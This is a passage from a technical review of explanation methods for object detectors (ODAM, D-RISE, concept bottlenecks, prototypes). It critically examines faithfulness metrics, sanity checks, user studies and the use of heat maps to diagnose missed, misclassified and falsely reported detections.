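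The heat maps became more concentrated. On CrowdHuman, the share of heat inside the correct person's box rose from 79.5% to 83.9%. In a small user study, people who saw only a heat map picked out the detected person about equally often with either kind of map (94.7% against 94.0%), but they were slightly more confident with the more concentrated ones.

However, faithfulness as measured on COCO fell, with the deletion score worsening from 72.68 to 74.45 and the insertion score from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the fact that neighbouring objects often serve as context, and separating objects well means not using that context.

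This explanation works best if the map lost the context but the detector still uses it. If the detector had also stopped using context, a map without it would be correct, and there would be no obvious reason for the scores to get worse. But the drop is only weak evidence for either reading, because the scores come from two different detectors and also depend on how each one handles missing pixels.

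The training could change the heat map without changing what the score depends on. ODAM explains FCOS from the output of the neck. If the earlier layers learn to copy information about the man into the positions on the woman, her score can still depend on him while all the heat lies on her. The loss penalises heat in the wrong place, and this copying would be one way to reduce that penalty.

### Concept bottlenecks

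A concept bottleneck model first computes scores for named concepts, such as "wheel", and then predicts the class from those scores. The concepts are a step in the model's calculation, unlike in probing, which tests a trained network for concepts. Training requires concept labels, and so far researchers have mostly used these models alongside detectors rather than inside them.

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a concept bottleneck to check an object detector used for driving. The method crops each detection out of the image, converts the crop to an edge map that is less sensitive to colour and lighting, and scores it for five body parts (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five car parts (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A small network then classifies the crop from these ten scores.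 If the detector reported a person and the network classifies the crop differently, the system raises an alarm, and an engineer can look up which body parts were missing.

On clean test images, the concept scores were right more than 90% of the time, and the classes were right 87% to 90% of the time. Catching a detector's errors was much harder. In the table, "invented" objects are detections that overlap no annotated object of their class, and "all false" detections also include badly placed boxes.

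| Detector, dataset and errors | Class | Alarms that were right | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO, invented | person | 20% | 4% |
| YOLOv5, COCO, invented | car | 26% | 12% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, all false | pedestrian | 83% | 1% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | pedestrian | 72% | 95% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, all false | car | 96% | 7% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | car | 81% | 56% |

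The low figures for COCO somewhat understate how well the check works. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the invented objects their check had missed and found that most reflected missing or inaccurate annotations. A crop of half a car also can't show whether the box is badly placed or the car is behind a tree.

The fine-tuned model did far better on KITTI, but it had been trained on SqueezeDet's correct and incorrect detections. Keser and colleagues do not report concept accuracy after fine-tuning, so the "leg" score may still track legs, or it may have shifted towards whatever features distinguish this detector's mistakes.

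Even a perfect check of this kind would not explain the detector, because a separate network performs the check. If the detector recognised a boat by the water outside its box, the crop would leave out most of that evidence. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a system that first detects and crops objects, then computes concepts for each crop and for the whole image, and uses them to make a prediction about the image. The concepts can explain that prediction, but not why the first step produced those boxes.

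A bottleneck inside the detector would also need care, because concept scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that classifiers given the true concept labels for each image identified birds with only about 37% accuracy. A bottleneck model that does much better must be using other information. For example, the difference between a "red wing" score of 0.58 and one of 0.62 could encode the shape of the beak.

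### Prototypes

Models that use prototypes don't need concept labels. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, describes the best-known one, the image classifier ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet compares patches of an image with learned prototypes and feeds the similarities to a linear layer. During training, it replaces each prototype with the features of a patch from a training image, so a person can look at that patch and see what a new image supposedly resembles.

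In *ProtoP-OD*, Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024) added a similar module to a detection transformer. The module represents each image position by the prototypes active there, and an extra loss term ties prototypes to object classes. They report a limited drop in accuracy and argue that the explanations justify it.

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, built prototypes into a one-stage detector. Each class has one prototype $\hat p_k$ of length 1 at every level of the feature pyramid. The detector compares it with the feature vector $z_{ij}$ at each position, adds a constant $b_k$ and converts the result into a score:

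$$S_{k,ij}=\sigma\big(\langle z_{ij},\hat p_k\rangle+b_k\big)$$

The scores for one class, enlarged and averaged over the levels, form the heat map without gradients or masks. On three datasets of dark or foggy photographs, PIEDet also improved mAP by 4.7%, 1.6% and 4.8% over its baseline at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

One training loss keeps the prototypes of different classes apart. It adds up how far each singular value of the prototype matrix is from 1. The singular values measure how far the prototype vectors spread in different directions. Two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 have singular values of 1.26 and 0.63, so the loss is 0.63. The loss would be zero if they were perpendicular. Another loss encourages the responses to fall on the objects.

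Xiang and colleagues argue that explanations added after detection can't guarantee faithfulness, whereas prototype responses take part in the decision. This is true of the last step, but the feature vector $z_{ij}$ is still the output of many layers that the map does not explain. If the comparison is a dot product, the formula is almost the same as the last layer of an ordinary detector, where each class also has a learned vector and a constant. Calling the vector a prototype doesn't make it easier to interpret, and the formula doesn't tie it to a training image. The map is also specific to a class rather than a detection, so a map for "dog" highlights every dog in the picture, and averaging mixes in pyramid levels that had no part in a given detection.

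### Whether the reasons changed

Erasing context from test images, as with EIVE's loss, could also show whether Odam-Train changed what the detector relies on. Suppose that painting over the man beside the woman lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.6 with ordinary training. If her score falls only to 0.85 with Odam-Train, the detector relies less on her neighbour. If it still falls to 0.6 although her map no longer shows him, only the map has changed. The experiment would need many images and several training runs, because two detectors can differ by chance.

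Maps from a method that the training did not target, such as D-RISE with the detector's confidence included in the mask weights, would also help. D-RISE masks the image itself, so copying information between positions inside the network can't hide the man's influence from it.

If a detector has an explicit intermediate step, an experimenter can change that step and see whether the output changes. For example, Wu and Song's detector could run with a different parse tree for the same proposal. If the label and box hardly change, they depended little on the original tree. In a concept bottleneck, setting the "wheel" score to zero should make "car" less likely. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 would remove most of the information hidden in the decimals, so a large fall in accuracy would show that the model had relied on it.

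## Measuring whether an explanation is right

Erasing a nearby object from a photograph shows whether that object matters to a detection. Scoring a whole heat map is harder because the detector's true reasons are unknown. Researchers compare the map with a substitute for them, such as a human annotation or the detector's response to altered images. Each substitute requires an assumption, and a good score means little if that assumption is false.

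### The pointing game

The pointing game counts a map as correct if its hottest point is on the object, so it assumes that the detector's strongest evidence is there. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. One of their detectors had learned to rely partly on a marker planted at the corner of every fire hydrant's box. A faithful map of that detector should highlight the marker, but the pointing game would usually count such a map as a miss if it used the hydrant's outline.

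Cui and Fan object that comparing maps with human annotations also assumes a good detector. If the map's hottest point misses the object, the explanation method may be at fault or the detector may have used something else, and the score doesn't show which.

A method can also get a perfect score without examining the detector. Suppose it always puts the map's hottest point at the centre of the detected box. If the box's IoU with the annotated box is above 0.5, their overlap covers more than half of the detected box. The overlap must then span more than half of the detected box's width and height, so it includes the centre. The method would score 100% on correct detections, although its maps contain no information about why the detector put the boxes there.

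The share of heat inside the box has the same weakness. A map that fills the detected box evenly would have more than 90% of its heat inside the annotated box whenever the IoU is above 0.9. ODAM's share on such detections was 73.1%.

### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion assume that the detector's response to a partly erased image shows what it used in the original, but they don't require the evidence to be on the object. The objections to masking apply here too, since black patches can add misleading edges or fail to hide a black cat.

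A detector's high confidence can also hide the effect of losing evidence. Suppose removing a patch lowers the raw score by 3 in two detectors. If the first starts from a raw score of 1, its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12. If the second starts from 10, its probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. Judging by the deletion curves, the patch would hardly seem to matter to the second detector.

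*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers that judge whether an image is fake. A first analysis with deletion curves ranked the classifiers in the opposite order to every other metric. The study therefore switched to a measure based on ranks. It divides each image into 8 × 8 patches, removes one patch at a time and compares the size of each effect with the patch's importance in a Grad-CAM map. If $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks and $n$ the number of patches, the Spearman correlation without ties is:

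$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For example, suppose a map ranks four patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true effects rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Ranks don't depend on the score's starting level, and an image with one missing patch looks more natural than one with half its pixels missing. But if either the front or the back of a car is enough for a detection, removing any single patch may change almost nothing, and the ranks would then depend mostly on small, accidental differences. Saturation is also less of a problem when researchers compare two maps of the same detection, because both curves start from the same score.

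Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same maps differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such tests into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. A deletion test compares images with more and more pixels missing, assesses each by the detector's score, and combines the scores into the area under the curve. Changing any of these choices can change the ranking, as it did for EIVE when Xiang and colleagues tracked the box's IoU instead of the class score.

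Combining insertion and deletion into one number also hides differences between maps. A map with an insertion score of 0.90 and a deletion score of 0.30 has a difference of 0.60, and so does a map with scores of 0.65 and 0.05. The first map is much better than the second at finding regions that suffice for the detection, but much worse at finding regions the detection needs.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) tested the metrics. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) report in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that the 2020 paper concluded that faithfulness metrics are statistically unreliable.

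### Judging a map by its attribution error

Cui and Fan want to replace these tests altogether. They argue that removing part of an image destroys the relationships that gave the rest its meaning, and they illustrate this with a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so removing him seems to show that he contributed everything.

This is a fair objection to measuring importance by removing one thing at a time, which would also give the woman full credit. The objection is weaker against the deletion test, which only evaluates the order of removal. Removing either the man or the woman first brings the score to zero at the first step, so both orders would do equally well on the test.

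Their alternative is the attribution error, which they also used to compare ODAM with integrated gradients. With $y$ for the output, $y'$ for the baseline's output and $M_{ij}$ for the map's values, whose sum Cui and Fan leave implicit, it is:

$$E=\Big|\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}-(y-y')\Big|$$

They say that a sufficiently small error is good reason to believe that a method works. But a completely flat map can have an error of zero, just like one that puts everything in a corner. With $N$ positions, it only has to assign the same share to each:

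$$M_{ij}=\frac{y-y'}{N}$$

Suppose the right side of a cat's box moves by 80 pixels, and an explanation splits that movement equally among the 800 positions in DETR's encoded image. Each position gets 0.1 pixels, so the cat, the sofa and the wall all appear equally important, yet the shares add up to exactly 80. Making this map takes two runs of the detector. For the left side of the box, it would have a lower error than Cui and Fan's own method, whose average error was 29.3 at best.

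The error also doesn't suit methods whose scores were never meant to add up to a change in output, such as attention weights and D-RISE's sums. A large error would not be evidence against them. Cui and Fan exclude Chefer and colleagues' attention rule from their comparison because the error doesn't apply to it.

They also take the small errors of maps from different layers as evidence that the maps are equally good, but flat maps from those layers would have small errors too.

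### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that neatly outlines a dog but would look the same for any network is more misleading than a flat map, which is easy to recognise as useless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some existing methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which finds outlines without any training, and warned against judging maps by eye alone.

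"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests for methods that explain a model's output with a saliency map. One replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and makes the map again. The other trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. If the map hardly changes, the method can't explain what the model learned.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the first test on D-RISE and report, without giving figures, that scrambling the weights made its maps unintelligible. This is expected because D-RISE builds its maps entirely from the detector's outputs, which are meaningless once the detector is scrambled. In Zhao and Chan's similar test of ODAM, both the predictions and their heat maps became completely wrong.

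Scrambling a detector's weights also changes its boxes, so a map can change, and pass this test, just because it follows its box. A map that only marks the centre of the detected box would pass if the experimenter used the scrambled detector's own boxes. Explaining the same box before and after scrambling would prevent this, although the scrambled detector might have no candidate near that box.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested four gradient methods on three detectors trained on COCO. Two were integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative signals at every ReLU. The other two averaged each of these over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. The team used the methods to explain both class scores and box coordinates, and scrambled the detectors' weights a quarter at a time, starting with the last layers.

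They then inspected the maps of 15 detections by eye for six properties. For example, a map from a fully scrambled detector should not look like an edge drawing, should not highlight only the original object and should not contain a checkerboard pattern. A method gained or lost 1 point for each property, and got an extra point if it gained at least one, so the highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | The same, averaged over noise | Integrated gradients | The same, averaged over noise |
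|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the method. The table supports this for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD, where all four methods scored the same. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU layers, so guided backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient there, and its score of 7 doesn't show that the discarding step that sets it apart is safe.

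When the weights of Faster R-CNN were scrambled, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern. The study's automatic measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns in two images. Its scores were misleading because the maps from the trained and scrambled models both contained a grid, which made their similarity score fairly high even though the grid had shifted.

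The label test used a different dataset, sonar images of marine debris such as chains and drink cartons. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one SSD on the correct labels and trained another on random labels and noisy boxes until it reached 80% mAP on its training images. All four methods gave different maps for the two detectors. For some objects, however, the maps differed only in texture and intensity, and rescaling a map for display removes differences in overall intensity.

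The study's conclusions conflict. In the discussion, Padmanabhan and colleagues say that every method passed the weight test, since every map changed. In the conclusion, they say that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, although they ran the label test only on SSD. The study rests on 15 detections scored by eye, so it is better evidence that results vary between detectors than that any particular detector is easy to explain.

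Failing a randomisation test may not be conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original failures may be artefacts of the chosen tasks. For example, if an image shows one object on a plain background, both a trained and a randomised network may respond mainly to the object because the image contains little else. Guided backpropagation passes their version of the test, which uses images with several objects or parts of objects.

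Passing the test proves even less. A program that generated random noise from the detector's weights would pass because its map would change whenever the weights did, yet the map would explain nothing.

### Faithfulness, localisation and speed in ODExAI

In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) proposed a common framework for scoring explanations of detectors on three dimensions. Localisation combines the pointing game with the share of heat inside the box. Faithfulness combines insertion, deletion and the difference between them. Complexity covers computing time and sparsity, which is the heat map's maximum divided by its mean after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

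They tested D-CLOSE, D-RISE and G-CAME on YOLOX, a one-stage detector without anchors, and on Faster R-CNN. D-CLOSE and D-RISE used 2,000 masks each. G-CAME combines feature maps with gradients, then multiplies the result by a Gaussian to suppress heatmap values far from the object. The table shows the results on COCO.

| Detector and method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | Sparsity | Seconds |
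|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, D-CLOSE | 0.881 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 25.0 | 70.1 |
| YOLOX, D-RISE | 0.769 | 86.6% | 18.5% | 4.4 | 98.7 |
| YOLOX, G-CAME | 0.644 | 94.3% | 67.2% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, D-CLOSE | 0.863 | 88.5% | 36.1% | 26.1 | 71.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, D-RISE | 0.715 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 5.9 | 99.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, G-CAME | 0.549 | 96.1% | 70.1% | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The order was the same on PASCAL VOC for both localisation measures and for the difference between insertion and deletion. D-CLOSE had the largest difference in all four combinations of detector and dataset, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it did so in three. The margin was sometimes tiny. With YOLOX on PASCAL VOC, D-CLOSE scored 0.676 and D-RISE 0.672, and D-RISE was better on deletion alone.

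Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off between methods that mask the image, which are faithful but slow, and methods like G-CAME, which are fast and localise well but are less faithful. The difference in speed is clear, at more than a hundredfold, but the trade-off between faithfulness and localisation is less certain. G-CAME's Gaussian keeps the heat near the object regardless of what the detector relied on, which helps it in the pointing game for the same reason that marking the centre of the box would. The masking methods have an advantage on insertion and deletion because those tests also hide pixels and measure the response. With only three methods compared, these two effects could produce most of the apparent trade-off.

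G-CAME came first for heat inside the box but last for sparsity, so it looks both the most and the least concentrated. Its sparsity of 2.84 on YOLOX corresponds to an average value of about 0.35. A single map with that average could have 67% of its heat inside the box only if the box filled at least 0.67 × 0.35, or about 24%, of the image. Most COCO objects are smaller. The reported figures are averages over many different images, so they don't prove an error, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

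D-CLOSE's high sparsity may come partly from its fusion step, which can concentrate the heat without changing how the pixels rank.

Nguyen and colleagues call their comparison a toy experiment and acknowledge that the framework cannot put the metrics on a common scale. They suggest comparing each method with a deliberately bad explanation. This would help because the centre of the box and an evenly filled box both beat all three methods on localisation for accurate detections.

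### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Grad-CAM's pointing-game score on COCO boxes was 52.3% in Petsiuk and colleagues' test and 26.7% in Zhao and Chan's. Petsiuk and colleagues included all detections from YOLOv3, while Zhao and Chan included only FCOS detections with an IoU above 0.9. On YOLOv3, Grad-CAM effectively displayed a single channel that contained the score being explained, while on FCOS it combined many channels from the neck. Because the tests differed in all these ways, the two scores don't show which difference mattered most.

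Scores for better methods also vary between tests. D-RISE's score on COCO boxes ranges from 59.3% for DETR in Xiang and colleagues' test to 96.6% for YOLOv3 in Petsiuk and colleagues'. A new method that scores 90% could therefore look much better or clearly worse than D-RISE, depending on which figure it is compared with.

The choice of averaging method can also change a score. Zhao and Chan average over objects, while Nguyen and colleagues describe averaging over classes. Suppose a method hits 30% of 900 people and 90% of 100 toasters. Its score is 36% averaged over objects but 60% averaged over classes.

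Deletion scores, where lower is better, can differ even more. Grad-CAM scored 0.076 in Petsiuk and colleagues' test and 92.79 out of 100 in Zhao and Chan's. Petsiuk and colleagues tracked D-RISE's similarity measure, whereas Zhao and Chan tracked the remaining confidence as a percentage. Zhao and Chan also filled deleted pixels with random values, while Nguyen and colleagues turned them black. Comparisons are safer within a single table, where the detector, the detections and the way of removing pixels stay the same.

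### Asking people which map is better

Petsiuk and colleagues asked 32 online workers to compare D-RISE's maps for two detectors, YOLOv3 (55.3% mAP) and the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1%). They chose 242 objects that both had detected correctly, so the detections didn't reveal which detector was stronger. Workers saw both maps for an object and rated on a five-point scale which was the better explanation. Each object got five responses. Workers preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the weaker one's in 27.4%.

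Zhao and Chan ran a similar test with ODAM on two versions of FCOS, which scored 42.3% and 36.6% mAP. For 120 objects, users favoured the stronger version's map in 38.2% of responses and the weaker one's in 28.6%. The two versions were much closer in accuracy than the detectors in the D-RISE test, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that ODAM is worse than D-RISE at revealing a detector's quality.

Another of their studies compared explanation methods on the same detections. Forty users each looked at 30 objects and ranked maps from four methods by how reasonable an insight each map gave into how the detector had found the object. The study used 120 objects in total, with ten responses for each.

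| Method | Ranked first | Ranked second | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 53.8% | 35.4% | 1.6 |
| D-RISE | 35.1% | 29.5% | 2.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.3% | 22.2% | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.9% | 12.9% | 3.3 |

These results measure plausibility, although Zhao and Chan describe them as user trust. The users saw only a photograph and some heat maps, so they could not tell what the detector had used. They could only judge whether a map matched their own idea of how to recognise the object.

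Comparing two detectors with the same explanation method is somewhat more informative. The preference for the stronger detector's maps suggests, much as a randomisation test does, that the maps contain some information about the detector, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right evidence. A weaker detector might miss the object under more of D-RISE's masks, which could make its map noisier and less appealing.

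Zhao and Chan tested whether people could pick out the detected person from a heat map, a task with a right answer. Ten users saw heat maps for CrowdHuman images and drew a box around the person they chose. Someone else, who didn't know which method had produced each map, checked the boxes. Users were right 94.0% of the time with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that ODAM shows which person a detection belongs to. But a plain outline of the detected box would show that too, so the result is little evidence of what made the detector recognise the person.

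### Comparing maps with human gaze

Eye tracking records where people look without asking for their opinion. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it to study YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, both trained on driving photographs. Participants searched each photograph for cars, trucks and buses, pressed a key when they thought they had found them all, and then clicked where the vehicles had been. One set of 160 photographs had 49 participants, and a second set of 160 had 27. The researchers combined all the participants' fixations on each photograph and blurred them into a single human attention map.

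They compared these with maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and two new variants that keep the gradient at each position, as ODAM does. They summed the maps of all detected objects, because the participants had searched for all the vehicles at once. They measured plausibility by similarity to the human map, and faithfulness by insertion and deletion.

The human maps generally scored higher on faithfulness than the gradient maps, meaning that where people looked was a better guide to which pixels affected the detector than the detector's own gradients. This may be partly because the gradient maps were noisy. Faster R-CNN's maps contained grid patterns, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the step that divides each proposal into 7 × 7 cells. The same step may have contributed to the checkerboards that Padmanabhan and colleagues saw.

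A human attention map can't faithfully explain a particular detector, however, because it would be identical for YOLOv5s, for Faster R-CNN and for either of them with scrambled weights, so it would fail the weight test completely. Its good score on insertion and deletion probably means that both people and detectors need the vehicles, and a smooth map covering the vehicles does well on these tests.

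Liu and colleagues then trained an explanation method, HAG-XAI, to produce maps that resemble human attention. It learns how to transform and blur the activations and gradients. For image classifiers, this training made the maps more plausible but less faithful. For detectors, it made them more plausible and more faithful, and the learned settings also worked on other datasets.

The improvement for detectors may come largely from removing noise, since the method learns only simple functions and how much to blur. That would be useful, but the training target still favours evidence that people also look at. If a detector recognised parked cars partly by the kerb beside them, a setting that made the kerb less prominent in the heatmap would bring the map closer to human gaze but make it a worse explanation of the detector.

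## Using explanations to diagnose detector errors

Most of the tests so far used correct detections, but developers often want an explanation because the detector made a mistake. It may have missed an object, given it the wrong class, drawn its box badly or reported something that isn't there. A heat map can suggest which part of the image was involved, but developers need further evidence to find and fix the part of the detector that failed.

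### Missed objects

A missed object has no detection to explain, so the experimenter gives D-RISE the annotator's box as the target, with a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The resulting map shows which regions, when left visible, bring the detector's candidates closest to the detection it should have made.

Petsiuk and colleagues computed a saliency map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They conclude that the detector treats straps as a sign of a backpack. They suggest that when a map highlights relevant features, the failure probably occurred in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. If a map highlights nothing relevant, they suspect that the detector never learned the necessary features.

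The conclusion about the straps is reasonable, but the map doesn't show which step of the detection failed. The "backpack" score may have been far too low even with the straps visible. D-RISE can hide this because its class term ignores the overall size of the probabilities. Suppose the best candidate has a probability of 0.04 for "backpack", 0.03 for "handbag" and almost nothing for other objects. If the background class is left out, the class similarity is 0.04/√(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.8, although 0.04 is too low for almost any confidence threshold. If the detector has an objectness score, a low value would reduce the total similarity.

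The detector's intermediate outputs are a better guide to where the failure occurred. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects through Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and distinguished five mechanisms behind the misses.

| What failed | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Proposals | No proposal or anchor overlaps the object enough |
| Box correction | A proposal overlaps the object enough, but no corrected box does |
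| Choice between classes | A corrected box fits, but only a wrong class scores above the threshold |
| Object against background | A corrected box fits, but no class scores above the threshold |
| Duplicate removal | A corrected box fits and has the right class, but NMS deleted it |

If a well-placed box around the backpack scores only 0.04 and no other class scores above the threshold, the detector classified the backpack as background. If that box scores 0.6, NMS may have deleted it in favour of a badly placed box that scored 0.8. The map of the straps could look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More training images of backpacks might help with the low score, while the NMS failure calls for scores that better reflect how well each box fits.

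Miller and colleagues found that the failure mechanisms differed significantly between benchmark photographs and images collected by robots, so a diagnosis made on COCO may not hold for a robot in a dark tunnel. They also don't treat the backbone as a possible cause, so a failure caused by poor backbone features will be attributed to a later step, such as the classifier. Their method doesn't show what in the image caused the failure, but a heat map can help identify it.

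Some heat maps confirm that a detector missed an object but do little to explain why. *FireRescue* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps for a baseline YOLO detector and an improved version. The baseline's maps showed almost no activation on the fire trucks it had missed, and the paper concludes that they "clearly reveal the reason". But a detector will often respond weakly to a truck it fails to recognise, whether the cause is smoke, an obstruction or a lack of similar training images.

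*AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a study of driving, found that in 46 images with missed cars, the detector's attention was mostly on the road. It links disrupted attention to low contrast from fog or rain. But fog could cause both the miss and the shift in attention by making the car hard to see. An experimenter could reduce the contrast of the car alone, then of the road alone, and see which change makes the detector miss the car.

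### Wrong classes

When a detector's box fits an object but has the wrong label, D-RISE can make one saliency map for the reported class and another for the correct class. Suppose a detector reports a television as a microwave. With the surroundings hidden, its output has a similarity of 0.6 to "TV" and 0.3 to "microwave". With the surroundings visible, the similarity to "TV" falls to 0.3 and the similarity to "microwave" rises to 0.8. Because the surroundings affect the two classes in opposite ways, subtracting one map from the other should highlight them.

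Petsiuk and colleagues show a real case of this error but give two explanations for it. In the text, they attribute the mistake to the context around the television, while in the figure caption they say that the detector confused the television's panel with a microwave's. Painting over the surroundings in one copy of the photograph and the panel in another would help decide between the two explanations.

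### Badly placed boxes

The same subtraction works for a badly placed box, with the predicted box and the annotator's box as the two targets. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the predicted box for an umbrella extended too far, and the difference between the maps highlighted the handle, which they take to be the cause. Removing the handle from the photograph and checking whether the side of the box moves back would test this directly.

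However, a bad box often doesn't come from the part of the detector that computes boxes. According to Miller and colleagues, when an object counts as missed because its only detection of the right class fits badly, the classifier is usually the cause. For example, one candidate might fit the umbrella with an IoU of 0.8 but score only 0.2, while another has an IoU of 0.4 and scores 0.7. The detector computed a good box but didn't choose it. A map explaining the bad box's coordinates won't show why, so the developer should also ask why the good box scored so low. A gradient method such as ODAM can start from that score if the developer keeps the candidates that the detector normally discards.

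### False alarms and the marker experiment

A false alarm is a detection that can be explained, but its true cause is usually unknown. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore introduced a known cause by placing a coloured circle at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO's training images. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs.

On clean test images, average precision (AP) fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while the other classes were unaffected. These are relative drops, so an AP of 50 would fall to about 44.5 or 43.7. The detector had come to rely partly on the marker, but it could still find most of the objects it would otherwise have found.

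Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the marker around in test images. When it was well away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a second hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map for this false detection highlighted the marker. Moving the marker inside a hydrant's box also made the detector draw a narrower box than when the marker was at the corner.

This is stronger evidence for the maps than a plausible story about a natural cue. The experimenters knew about the marker before they made any map, and they could move it without changing anything else in the photograph. If a map of the false alarm had highlighted only the grass, they would have had good reason to doubt the map. With a natural cue, such as the water around a boat, people can explain almost anything the map highlights. The boat, the water and the horizon also tend to appear together, so a wrong explanation is easy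 to miss.

Even here, the paper gives two explanations for why the biased detector reported a hydrant as a bottle. The text attributes the error to the similar shapes of the two objects' tops, while the figure caption attributes it to the marker. Running the detector on the same photograph without the marker would show whether the marker was necessary for the error.

The experiment is also a limited test of D-RISE. A small, bright circle is probably easier to detect than a cue spread over the whole background, and Petsiuk and colleagues give examples instead of reporting how often the maps highlighted the circle. A map can also highlight a planted cue and miss other evidence, as D-RISE's did with the aeroplane in Yamauchi and colleagues' marker test.

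### Average maps for a class

Some patterns are easier to see across many detections than in a single heat map. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped all the detections of a class along with their surroundings, resized the crops and averaged their heat maps. For the hydrants, the average map had a conspicuous spot in the top left corner, which could have alerted a developer who didn't know about the marker.

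They also made average maps for detectors trained on the ordinary COCO images. The map for sinks was bright above the box, where the tap usually is. COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the sink's box, so the detector had apparently learned to use it as context. For people, the upper body mattered most. For giraffes, the whole body was bright, and the average map showed the outlines of giraffes facing both left and right.

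Averaging maps works best for cues that stay in the same place relative to the object. Dogs helped Dreyer and colleagues' detector find frisbees, but a dog can be on any side of a frisbee, so an average map would blur this cue. Petsiuk and colleagues also grouped similar maps, a method that had earlier revealed a classifier's reliance on a watermark. They found nothing comparable in COCO, and some groups differed only in which way the objects faced.

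An average map includes only objects the detector found, so it can suggest which objects the detector might miss but doesn't test this. One could test this for sinks by painting over the taps and counting how many sinks the detector then misses.

### Correcting errors by hiding regions

Chen and colleagues also applied Visual Precision Search to Grounding DINO's errors, again with the annotator's box and the correct class as the target. They revealed the regions in order of rank and counted an error as corrected if, at any point, the detector produced a box with an IoU above 0.5 and a score for the correct class above the detector's usual threshold. The table compares the method with Grad-CAM and with D-RISE, the closest alternative in performance.

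| Errors | Insertion, D-RISE | Insertion, Visual Precision Search | Corrected, Grad-CAM | Corrected, D-RISE | Corrected, Visual Precision Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, COCO | 0.217 | 0.336 | 38.4% | 50.3% | 69.7% |
| Wrong class, LVIS | 0.125 | 0.178 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 53.3% |
| Missed, COCO | 0.154 | 0.210 | 16.4% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| Missed, LVIS | 0.070 | 0.116 | 5.4% | 18.7% | 30.2% |

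The gains in insertion score over D-RISE range from 36.7% for missed objects on COCO to 64.3% for missed objects on LVIS. The corrections show that other parts of the image often contributed to an error. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the detector missed one object because of similar objects nearby and another because of its surroundings.

But Grad-CAM also corrected 38.4% of the wrong classes on COCO, although its hottest point was on the object in only 17.5% of correct detections. Hiding almost any large part of the image may therefore correct some errors. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would show how many.

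Visual Precision Search also uses the correct answer to choose which regions to reveal. Its success rate measures how often it can find a partial image in which the detector identifies the object correctly. A car on the road has no access to the correct answer, so it couldn't use the same search to correct its detector.

Restoring a detection by hiding image regions shows that those regions influenced the error, but not how. Suppose Grounding DINO misses a bear but finds it once a black patch hides a second bear. The encoder may have mixed features of the second bear into the first one's position, or the second bear's query may have suppressed the first one's in the decoder. Hiding the second bear removes both influences at once, and the patch itself may have helped by making the first bear's outline clearer.

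Blocking attention between the two bears' queries while leaving the photograph unchanged would test the second explanation. Revealing the hidden regions one at a time also helps, because a search may hide dozens of regions when only one caused the problem.

### Repairs based on a diagnosis

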